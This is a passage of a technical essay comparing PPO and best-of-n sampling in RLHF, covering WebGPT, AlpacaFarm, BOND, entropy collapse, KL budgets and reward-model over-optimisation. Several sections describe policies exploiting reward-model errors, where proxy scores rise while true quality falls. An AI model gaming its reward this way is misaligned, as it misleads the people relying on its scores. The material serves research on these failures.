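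PPO moves computation from answering to training. The 175-billion-parameter run lasted 18 iterations, each with 256 steps in 256 parallel copies of the browser, for a total of about 1.2 million completions. If a browsing session takes 50 completions, best-of-64 needs 3,200 per question, so the whole PPO run generated roughly as many completions as best-of-64 would use on 370 questions. Gradient updates add to the training compute, but if a trained policy could match best-of-64 with a single answer, a widely used system would soon save more compute than training took.

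### Hindsight and lucky searches

Part of best-of-64's gain in WebGPT was probably unattainable for any policy with one attempt. Suppose a search returns eight links that look equally promising, but only one leads to a clear explanation. A session that opens one link has a one-in-eight chance of finding that page, however well the policy chooses. The chance that 64 such sessions all miss it is only about 2 in 10,000. Because the reward model scores the finished answers, it can favor one that came from a lucky click.

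Training can't teach a policy to make that click reliably, because it gets the useful information only after choosing. The policy could learn to open more links before answering, and the limit of 100 actions left some room for this, but it still couldn't read as many pages as 64 separate sessions.

GopherCite had a milder version of the same advantage. Menick and colleagues cycled through the top search results, showing the model one document per sample. Choosing the best of 64 answers therefore also meant choosing among documents, while a single answer relied on just one.

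Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's answering stage explained slightly more of the variance in reward scores than browsing did. If each stage accounts for about half the variance, and the two are independent, then the scores of 64 answers written from one fixed set of references would have 71% of the full standard deviation. Choosing the best of them would gain $1.66s$ instead of $2.34s$. Choosing among browsing sessions would then supply about 30% of the full gain, and some of that would reflect good decisions that a policy could learn. The gain from fixed references alone would still exceed PPO's estimated gain of about one standard deviation, so lucky searches can't explain the whole gap.

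Summarisation is a useful check because it involves no searching. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. The best of 16 summaries from the supervised model beat a single PPO summary, both on Reddit posts and on news articles that neither model had trained on. On general instructions, however, a single PPO answer beat best-of-16 on all three test sets. The team did not investigate why, but noted that the tasks and training procedures differed.

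### Training the gain into a single answer

One way to equalise the compute used to answer a prompt is to use best-of-n sampling only during training. In best-of-n fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each training prompt and is then trained, by supervised learning, on the one the reward model scores highest. After training, it generates only one answer per prompt.

Meta used this method for its chat models, and *Llama 2* (2023) contrasts it with PPO in terms of breadth and depth. Best-of-n fine-tuning samples many answers to each prompt, all from a fixed model before training begins. PPO samples one answer per prompt, from a policy that has already learned from earlier answers. Repeating best-of-n fine-tuning over several rounds makes this difference smaller. Meta used only best-of-n fine-tuning until its fourth round, then trained the resulting model further with PPO. Any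 gain from PPO therefore came on top of best-of-n fine-tuning and doesn't show which method would have done better alone.

Best-of-n fine-tuning also had problems. Meta trained its third model only on samples from the second, and the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its best answers.

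*AlpacaFarm* (2023) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 examples, then applied several methods to it. Human annotators compared the resulting models' answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The researchers also repeated the whole process with simulated annotators built from language models.

| Method | Answers drawn per instruction | Win rate, human feedback | Win rate, simulated feedback |
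|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 1 | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Starting model | 1 | 44.3% | 36.7% |

Each figure has a margin of 1.7 or 1.8 points, which matches one standard error for 805 instructions. When each model gave one answer per instruction, PPO beat best-of-n fine-tuning by 9.4 points under human feedback, nearly four standard errors of the difference. Its 4.4-point lead over best-of-1,024 is less certain because it is just under two standard errors.

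Length may explain part of PPO's result, because PPO tended to make answers longer and both human and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. The best-of-n figure may also understate what selection can do, because win rates fell once optimisation went too far, and 1,024 is a very large number of draws. Even with these cautions, best-of-n fine-tuning did poorly under human feedback, keeping only 1.4 points of best-of-n sampling's 6.4-point gain. Under simulated feedback, it kept 5.2 of 8.3 points.

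Was the rest of the gain impossible to train into the policy? Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out the exact distribution of answers that best-of-n sampling produces. When the chance of drawing the same answer twice is negligible, it is

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) = \pi_0(y)\; n\; p(y)^{\,n-1},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $p(y)$ is the share of its answers that score no higher than $y$. For $n=64$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times more likely. One at the 95th percentile becomes 2.5 times more likely, and a median answer practically disappears.

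This distribution is also the exact solution to an ordinary RLHF problem. If the reward is $\ln p(y)$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$, the optimal policy's multiplier, $\exp(r/\beta)$, becomes $p(y)^{n-1}$, as in the formula above. A perfect optimiser would therefore learn the best-of-64 distribution if the reward were the logarithm of an answer's percentile and the penalty coefficient were 1/63. In a task like summarisation, a policy could in principle get the full benefit of 64 draws from a single draw. The same is not true of browsing, because training can change the policy's actions but not what the web returns.

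The logarithm also gives more weight to avoiding bad answers than to finding the best ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9 points, while moving from the median to the top gains only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis may make best-of-n harder to exploit than a raw reward score.

Their analysis also suggests why best-of-n fine-tuning fell short in AlpacaFarm. Fine-tuning on winning answers minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the policy. This penalises the policy for missing any good answer but only lightly for producing bad ones, so the policy can end up too spread out. Minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction leads to a policy-gradient update much like REINFORCE. It penalises answers that best-of-n sampling would rarely return, but can collapse the policy onto a few outputs.

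Sessa and colleagues combined the two. On a news summarisation task with $n=8$, the mixture brought the policy close to the best-of-n distribution in both directions. It raised the reward percentile about as much as the policy-gradient version alone, and more than plain fine-tuning on the winners.

The full method, J-BOND, learns in small steps to avoid drawing large sets of answers. Taking the best of 2 answers from a policy that already matches best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so six perfect rounds would reach best-of-64. For each prompt, J-BOND draws one answer from the current policy and two from an anchor, which is a moving average of earlier policies. It trains on the better anchor answer and penalises the policy's own answer by $\ln 16$ if it scores below both. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln 2$, which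 matches the ideal reward of $\ln 0.5$.

On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline did at any of four penalty strengths. The comparison did not include PPO, and the reward model supplied the scores. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

Best-of-n fine-tuning has remained attractive because it is simpler to run than PPO. *RAFT* (2023) describes a version that repeats the sampling and fine-tuning. It typically converged faster and more reliably than PPO, needed less tuning, and used less memory because generation and training could run separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later drew between 10 and 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and kept the one the reward model scored highest for supervised training.

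Comparing the methods at equal inference compute therefore removes most of the case against PPO as a way to improve a single answer. PPO clearly beat best-of-n fine-tuning in AlpacaFarm, and none of these experiments shows best-of-n fine-tuning beating it on quality. But by the rough estimate above, PPO gained only about as much as best-of-4 in WebGPT, although fixed references alone would have allowed a gain of about $1.66s$. Its gain also largely disappeared when both models drew many answers, which extra computation can't explain because both drew the same number.

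### Does RL narrow the spread?

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from both the supervised model and the PPO policy, then compared each model's summaries of the same post with one another. They counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings with a sentence-embedding model, and checked for contradictions between summaries. PPO's summaries were much less diverse on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

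Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful loss of diversity. However, the researchers suspected that their measures suited short outputs and that PPO's longer answers distorted the results, so these tests don't show that PPO preserved diversity there. PPO's diversity clearly fell on the task where it lost to best-of-16, but that drop can't explain the loss, because PPO gave only one answer and the 16 answers came from the supervised model. Lower diversity could explain a poor result for the best of 16 PPO answers, but the study did not report that comparison.

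When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both performance and the diversity of answers to each prompt fell, even though a stronger penalty should hold the policy closer to the more varied starting model. Menick and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop GopherCite's RL policy from settling on one high-reward answer. They tried several strengths and accepted less diversity in return for higher reward. They also limited supervised training to 60 steps, partly to preserve the original model's entropy.

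Their suspicion that A2C had reduced diversity fits its smaller gain from extra draws on Natural Questions. Many of those questions have a single name as their answer, so extra draws help little if the policy keeps giving the same wrong name. A general loss of diversity should have reduced the A2C policy's gain on ELI5 too, but there it gained about as much as the supervised model. It may have lost diversity mainly on short factual answers, or its extra training on ELI5 questions may have made up for the loss.

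Variety helps best-of-n sampling only if the answers differ in quality. Two summaries can use different words and get the same score, so the diversity measures above are indirect evidence. *Llama 2* gives more direct evidence by plotting the highest reward among 1 to 100 answers at different sampling temperatures. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution towards likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. If a token has a probability of 90% and there is only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 lowers that probability to about 85%.

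In *Llama 2*, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers after RLHF was between 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta concluded that RLHF had changed the right setting. This suggests that the trained policy was too concentrated at ordinary temperatures for best-of-n sampling to work well, and that raising the temperature recovered some useful variety. This complicates the early comparisons, because a temperature that suits the starting model may be too low for the RL policy, and using it for both would understate what RL and best-of-n sampling can do together. Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for their main systems, which sampled from the supervised model.

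### Exploration during training

Low diversity can also hold RL back during training, because a policy learns only from the answers it samples. For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, with a single parameter setting the log-odds between them. If the better answer has probability $p$ and scores $\Delta$ more, the average policy gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta$. This is $0.25\Delta$ at $p=0.5$ but only about $0.01\Delta$ at $p=0.01$, so the policy learns to prefer the better answer about 25 times more slowly. If that answer never appears, the policy learns nothing about it. Best-of-n sampling also needs the better answer to appear, but can return it after sampling it once.

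In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) argued that RL would take impractically long to promote a good token unless the pretrained translation model already gave it a high probability. They also suspected that much of RL's apparent benefit had little to do with the reward. Training concentrated the models' probability on tokens that were already likely, and a constant reward improved translations about as much as a real one. A constant reward contains no information about quality, and the average REINFORCE update it produces is zero, so the improvement must have come from a side effect of training.

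Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested these claims more widely in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, including on models that had to adapt to a new kind of text. Their results contradicted the view that sharper distributions account for RL's success. The amount of exploration and the scaling of the reward were both important, and under suitable settings the models did learn from the reward. Sharpening can therefore produce some of the gains, but RL has other effects too.

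WebGPT reports that tuning the supervised model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the initial gap between that model and PPO. After this tuning, PPO was still preferred 58% of the time. Some of PPO's original advantage was evidently available without RL, perhaps because a lower temperature also sharpens the distribution, but some of it was not.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why policy gradients tend to sharpen a distribution even when the reward is informative. Under a simplifying assumption about how tokens' gradients interact, the expected change in entropy at one point in an answer satisfies

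$$\Delta H \;\propto\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big],$$

where $a$ is a possible next token, $A(a)$ its advantage, $\pi(a)$ its probability, and $L(a)$ its log-probability minus the average. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the good ones.

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the likely token is better and its probability rises to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare token is better and its probability rises to 0.2, entropy increases to 0.50. A good pretrained model usually assigns more probability to better tokens, so the first case is more common and entropy tends to fall. Some of this fall is successful learning, but it is harmful if it happens before the policy has tried good but less likely answers.

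PPO can speed up the loss of entropy because it takes several gradient steps on the same samples. Clipping limits how much entropy can change in one round, but the usual clipping at 0.2 restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while one with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. DAPO, a more recent variant, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more.

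Petrenko and colleagues tested several methods on Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using competition mathematics and tasks that required operating apps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses PPO's clipped updates but replaces the value function with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. Training with GRPO reduced the policy's entropy by nearly 90%. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), which used each batch for only one update, reduced it considerably less.

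Higher entropy during training correlated with better test accuracy, especially on the app tasks. Entropy at the end of training mattered less than entropy along the way, which fits the idea that low diversity hurts by limiting what the policy tries. When models were trained on one kind of task and then the other, those trained first with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with methods that preserved more entropy did better.

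Part of the collapse came from rounding in the software. Many training systems round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format. This biases PPO's probability ratios upwards, so tokens that should become more likely reach the upper limit too soon. In one experiment, removing the rounding and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made DAPO's entropy rise instead of fall. Some earlier reports of entropy collapse may therefore reflect numerical errors as well as the algorithms.

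These results don't carry over directly to WebGPT or GopherCite, because the newer experiments rewarded correct final results instead of using a model of human preferences, and GRPO has no value function. WebGPT's PPO run also went through each batch only once. GopherCite's A2C, which doesn't reuse batches, still gained less from drawing more answers on Natural Questions. RL can reduce diversity even when batches aren't reused, though reuse can make the loss worse.

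The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its distribution spread out. Nakano and colleagues deliberately left it out of WebGPT. They pointed out that it is equivalent to penalising the policy for moving away from a uniform distribution over tokens, which is an arbitrary reference. Splitting one token into two identical ones would change the bonus without changing the text. They relied instead on the KL penalty, though it was weak, to prevent collapse, and monitored entropy during training.

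An entropy bonus would not have been an easy fix. Petrenko and colleagues note that a fixed bonus can't adjust as entropy changes, and that calculating it exactly takes a lot of memory for models with large vocabularies. Their alternative adjusts each token's advantage according to the token's probability. It doubles the strength of this adjustment when entropy falls below its starting level and halves the strength when entropy rises above it. The method kept entropy steady and improved test scores when applied to GRPO.

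### Training for the best of n

PPO in WebGPT maximised the average score of one answer, so it was not directly rewarded for preserving variety, but the evaluation then took the best of up to 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the RL objective to match how people would use the policy. In the normal model above, that means maximising $m + 2.34s$ instead of $m$, so increasing the spread $s$ by 0.1 raises the objective as much as increasing the average $m$ by 0.234.

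The gradient of this objective has a simple form. If the policy draws answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j r_j\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(\max_j r_j - \max_{j\neq i} r_j\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\Big].$$

The second maximum is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on answer $i$. The weight is zero for every answer except the highest-scoring one, whose weight is its score minus the next-highest score.

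If four answers score 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, ordinary REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline gives them weights of 0.73, −0.07, −0.20 and −0.47, so training makes the last three less likely. The best-of-4 objective gives the first answer a weight of 0.6 and the others zero. A risky answer that fails isn't penalized as long as another one succeeds, so the policy can keep trying unusual approaches. But most samples provide no training signal, and the policy's average answer may get worse.

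Several teams have since developed this idea. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how Balashankar and colleagues adjust the training reward to account for later best-of-n selection. Researchers working on mathematics and programming often measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Petrenko and colleagues cite several studies in which RL improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k, much as PPO helped WebGPT's single answers more than its best-of-n results. They also cite a 2025 method that trains for pass@k directly.

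Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, designed supervised and RL methods that optimise the response best-of-n sampling returns, and these improved best-of-n performance. The resulting models mixed their strongest responses with more varied ones that might suit a particular prompt better, which preserves variety that ordinary RL tends to remove.

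## Did PPO move too far from the starting model?

WebGPT's largest PPO policy finished training about 12 nats of KL divergence from its supervised starting model. Best-of-64 sampling, whose answers labellers preferred, was only about 3 nats away. The further a policy moves from its starting model, the more it can raise the reward model's score, but the more likely it is to produce answers unlike the human-judged ones used to train the reward model.

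PPO could have used this KL budget badly in two ways. It might have moved away from the starting model without raising the reward model's score much, which would make it an inefficient optimiser. Or it might have raised the score a lot without improving the answers, which is over-optimisation. A KL penalty set too low would allow both.

### What best-of-n sampling costs

If the starting model almost never repeats an answer, the divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on $n$. As the previous section showed, selection multiplies an answer's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's rank, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score lower. This factor is also the density of the selected answer's rank, because all $n$ draws rank below $u$ with probability $u^n$, whose derivative is $n u^{n-1}$.

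The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The second integral equals $-1/n$. For $n=4$, the formula gives $1.39-0.75=0.64$ nats.

Nakano and colleagues measured PPO's divergence over a whole browsing session. Best-of-n sampling in WebGPT also selects whole sessions, so its divergence can be compared with PPO's.

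| WebGPT model | n in the main evaluation | Best-of-n divergence | PPO divergence when training stopped | n with the same divergence as PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters | 4 | 0.64 nats | 10.5 nats | about 99,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 16 | 1.84 nats | 6.8 nats | about 2,400 |
| 175 billion parameters | 64 | 3.17 nats | about 12 nats | about 440,000 |

For large $n$ the formula is close to $\ln n - 1$, so reaching 12 nats takes about $e^{13}$, or 440,000, browsing sessions per question, nearly 7,000 times as many as best-of-64 uses. Best-of-n sampling moves away from the starting model slowly as $n$ grows, because doubling the number of answers adds less than 0.7 nats.

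By the rough estimate in the previous section, PPO improved WebGPT's answers about as much as best-of-4 sampling would have. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the starting model, and PPO's was nearly 19 times as large.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all $n$ draws produce it, so with many draws it almost always returns the better one. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats for $n=64$ and keeps growing with $n$.

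The formula is accurate as long as drawing the same answer twice is very unlikely. That should hold for WebGPT's long sessions, but it may not for GopherCite's factual questions, which often have a single name as their answer. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was already too high at about 20 draws. The error can only make best-of-n look further from the starting model than it is, so correcting it would widen the gap with PPO.

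### The most that a given distance can achieve

To judge whether PPO used its 12 nats well, it helps to know what a perfect optimiser would have done with them. It would reach the exact solution of the penalised objective described earlier, which in full is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The proof takes one step. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the penalised objective gives, for each prompt,

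$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Any other policy falls short of the maximum objective by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the reweighting raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, and combining the two gives

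$$\text{largest possible gain} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The gain can grow only with the square root of the distance from the starting model, so four times the distance allows only twice the gain. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier experiments with both RL and best-of-n sampling found this pattern, and that later theory established it as an upper limit.

At best-of-4's divergence of 0.64 nats, the largest possible gain is $1.13s$, and best-of-4 gains $1.03s$. At 3.17 nats, the limit is $2.52s$, and best-of-64 gains $2.34s$. Both gains are more than 90% of the limit. At 12 nats, the limit is $4.9s$, but PPO's improvement as judged by labellers was equivalent to only about $1s$. That comparison alone doesn't prove that PPO optimised badly, because its reward-model score might have risen much more than the quality of its answers.

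Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, used win rate, which is how often a policy's answer scores higher than one from the starting model. This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If we draw $n+1$ answers from the starting model, then give $n$ to best-of-n and keep one for comparison, each answer is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time and best-of-64 wins 98.5%.

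The policy with the highest possible win rate at a given divergence reweights answers by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is an answer's rank and $c$ sets how far the policy moves. Gui and colleagues showed that this policy's win rate is less than one percentage point higher than that of best-of-n. The gap is largest at $n=2$, where their formulas give about 67.6% for the optimal policy and 66.7% for best-of-2, and it almost disappears at $n=64$. Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods had nearly the same trade-off in a small example with only three possible answers, although they gave those answers quite different probabilities.

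PPO could do at most slightly better than best-of-n sampling at the same divergence from the starting model, however well the team tuned it. Its possible advantages were that it needed only one sample per question and could move further from the starting model than was practical with best-of-n. Later comparisons are consistent with this. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) summarises earlier work in which best-of-n often achieved a better win rate for a given divergence than RL with a KL penalty.

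These win rates assume the reward model is the judge. WebGPT's labellers preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time, compared with 98.5% when the reward model judges, because people disagree about answers of similar quality and the reward model makes mistakes.

Moving further also lets a policy exploit those mistakes more. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to bound the harm from reward-model errors. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-64 would return such an answer at most 0.64% of the time. A policy that gave only such answers could have a divergence of as little as $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. PPO's divergence was 12 nats, which was enough,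 in principle, for it to give only such answers.

### How quality changes with distance

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with a range of penalty strengths against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, labellers' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

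One of these policies was 250 nats from the starting model. The largest best-of-n test in the same study chose from 2,048 summaries, which corresponds to a distance of 6.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling can over-optimise too, but nobody could draw enough answers to get near 250 nats.

Human judgements are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a reward model. Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better.

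The team trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then used PPO or best-of-n sampling to optimise a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. They ran PPO without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the best-of-n tests, shows over-optimisation. With ten draws, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on individual questions vary erratically like this, but averages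 over many questions followed smooth curves.

Gao and colleagues described these curves using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe how strongly quality improves at first, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Under the first formula, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at peak quality. Under the second, RL does so at about 7.4 times, so its decline is more gradual.

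The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with more training comparisons. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two policy sizes are thin evidence, but they give no reason to think that WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy over-optimised just because it was large.

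PPO had to diverge much further from the starting model than best-of-n did before its answers improved, and also before they got worse again. Gao and colleagues suggested that this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of updates when there was no penalty.

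PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when the team compared them at the same proxy score instead of the same divergence. At low proxy scores, PPO's answers had somewhat lower gold scores than best-of-n's. But PPO reached a higher peak gold score, even though it moved further from the starting model.

This result may not hold for human feedback. The gold model and the proxies were related networks, so they may have shared mistakes that people would have noticed. The labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

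The RL formula also estimates how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each stage. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $b'd\ln k$. Five stages would add $1.6\,b'd$. This may partly explain why Anthropic's PPO policies, trained with about five weeks of fresh comparisons, did so well against best-of-64.

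### Did distance cause the poor results?

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised, because changes to a policy that have nothing to do with reward also add to the divergence. Suppose a model uses four equally good openings equally often, and training makes it always use the same one. This adds $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, which is about the divergence from best-of-10 sampling, even though the model's answers are no better than before.

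Small changes of this kind add up over a long browsing session. Suppose a session contains 100 points where the starting model picks the most likely token 90% of the time. A policy that always picks that token moves $100\times(-\ln 0.9)=10.5$ nats from the starting model, as far as WebGPT's smallest PPO model moved. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also moves a model away from its original distribution, and Nakano and colleagues sampled their supervised models at 0.8. Much of PPO's 12 nats could therefore be the loss of entropy discussed in the previous section, with little exploitation of the reward model.

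Even two methods that only select among finished answers can have different win rates at the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing until an answer scores above a threshold. If a quarter of answers pass, the threshold method takes four draws on average, wins 87.5% of the time and has a divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 wins less often, at 80%, but has a divergence of only 0.64 nats. With enough draws to reach 1.39 nats, best-of-n would win about 91% of the time, more than the threshold method does at that divergence.

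A better test is to compare the quality of PPO's and best-of-n's answers at the same reward-model score. If the extra distance was harmful, PPO's answers should have been worse. Stiennon and colleagues found similar quality at equal scores, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found PPO slightly worse at first and better at its peak. Neither result suggests that distance did much harm on its own, at least in tasks where the reward model's training data suited the policy.

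If WebGPT's policy had moved too far from the starting model, stopping training earlier should also have helped. Nakano and colleagues partly checked this by using human evaluations to compare a couple of divergence budgets for the 175-billion-parameter model. They presumably chose about 12 nats because another budget did no better. They didn't repeat the human evaluations for the smaller models, whose budgets they based on the large model's results.

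However, WebGPT reports that its second reward model predicted human preferences well as long as RL had not been used to optimise against a reward model. This suggests that PPO's scores were less trustworthy than best-of-n's, though the paper gives no figures for PPO.

The training objective allows a sharper check. With $\beta=0.02$, best-of-64's gain of 0.75 reward points comes with a penalty of about 0.06, which leaves 0.69. PPO's penalty at 12 nats was 0.24, so it would have needed a gain of 0.93 points to do as well by its own objective. Its 58% win rate with labellers corresponds to only 0.32 points. So there are two possibilities:

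- PPO's reward-model score rose by 0.93 points or more, and about two-thirds of that gain was illusory.
- PPO's score rose by less, and training stopped well short of the best policy that its objective allowed.

The published results don't include the score that would settle the question. Both problems may have been present, but neither would mean that 12 nats was itself too far from the starting model. A better optimiser could have achieved more at the same distance, and with a better reward model, more of the gain would have been real.

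A model can be trained to give higher-reward single answers without PPO's inefficiency. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8 sampling, using both the best and the worst of eight answers to each prompt. Its answers often beat the starting model's when scored by a reward model, and it changed little in other ways. Sessa and colleagues' method also got more reward relative to its divergence than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. Neither comparison included PPO, but both show that a trained policy can stay close to best-of-n's efficient tradeoff between reward and divergence.

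### How strong should the penalty be?

WebGPT's penalty was too weak to set the policy's final distance. With the previous section's estimate of 0.32 points for one standard deviation, the normal model puts the optimum for $\beta=0.02$ at

$$\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2} = \frac{0.32^2}{2\times 0.02^2} \approx 128 \text{ nats}.$$

$\beta$ would have to be about 0.065, more than three times as large, for the optimum to lie at 12 nats. Real scores surely stop following a normal distribution long before 128 nats, so that figure is only a rough guide. But it is consistent with the team's reliance on early stopping. Nakano and colleagues explained that their large batches made the divergence grow slowly at first, so early stopping could partly replace tuning the coefficient.

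Gao and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would produce better answers by training the same policy with several penalty strengths. Stronger penalties made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but at any given divergence, its gold score was the same as that of a policy trained without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping training early.

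The penalty raised the proxy score at each divergence but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and real quality. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the team could not explain why. They cautioned that different hyperparameters might change these results.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were best with a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The penalty could still be acting only like early stopping if the runs without it continued past the point where quality peaked. Stopping those runs sooner might have worked just as well, but the reported sweep varied only the coefficient.

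WebGPT used a KL coefficient of 0.02, which was at the upper end of InstructGPT's best range. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main summarisation runs. These coefficients are comparable only if the projects' rewards are on the same scale. The same coefficient can also have very different effects on a short summary and on a whole browsing session.

When Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a target divergence instead of fixing the coefficient, they updated it after each batch as follows:

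$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

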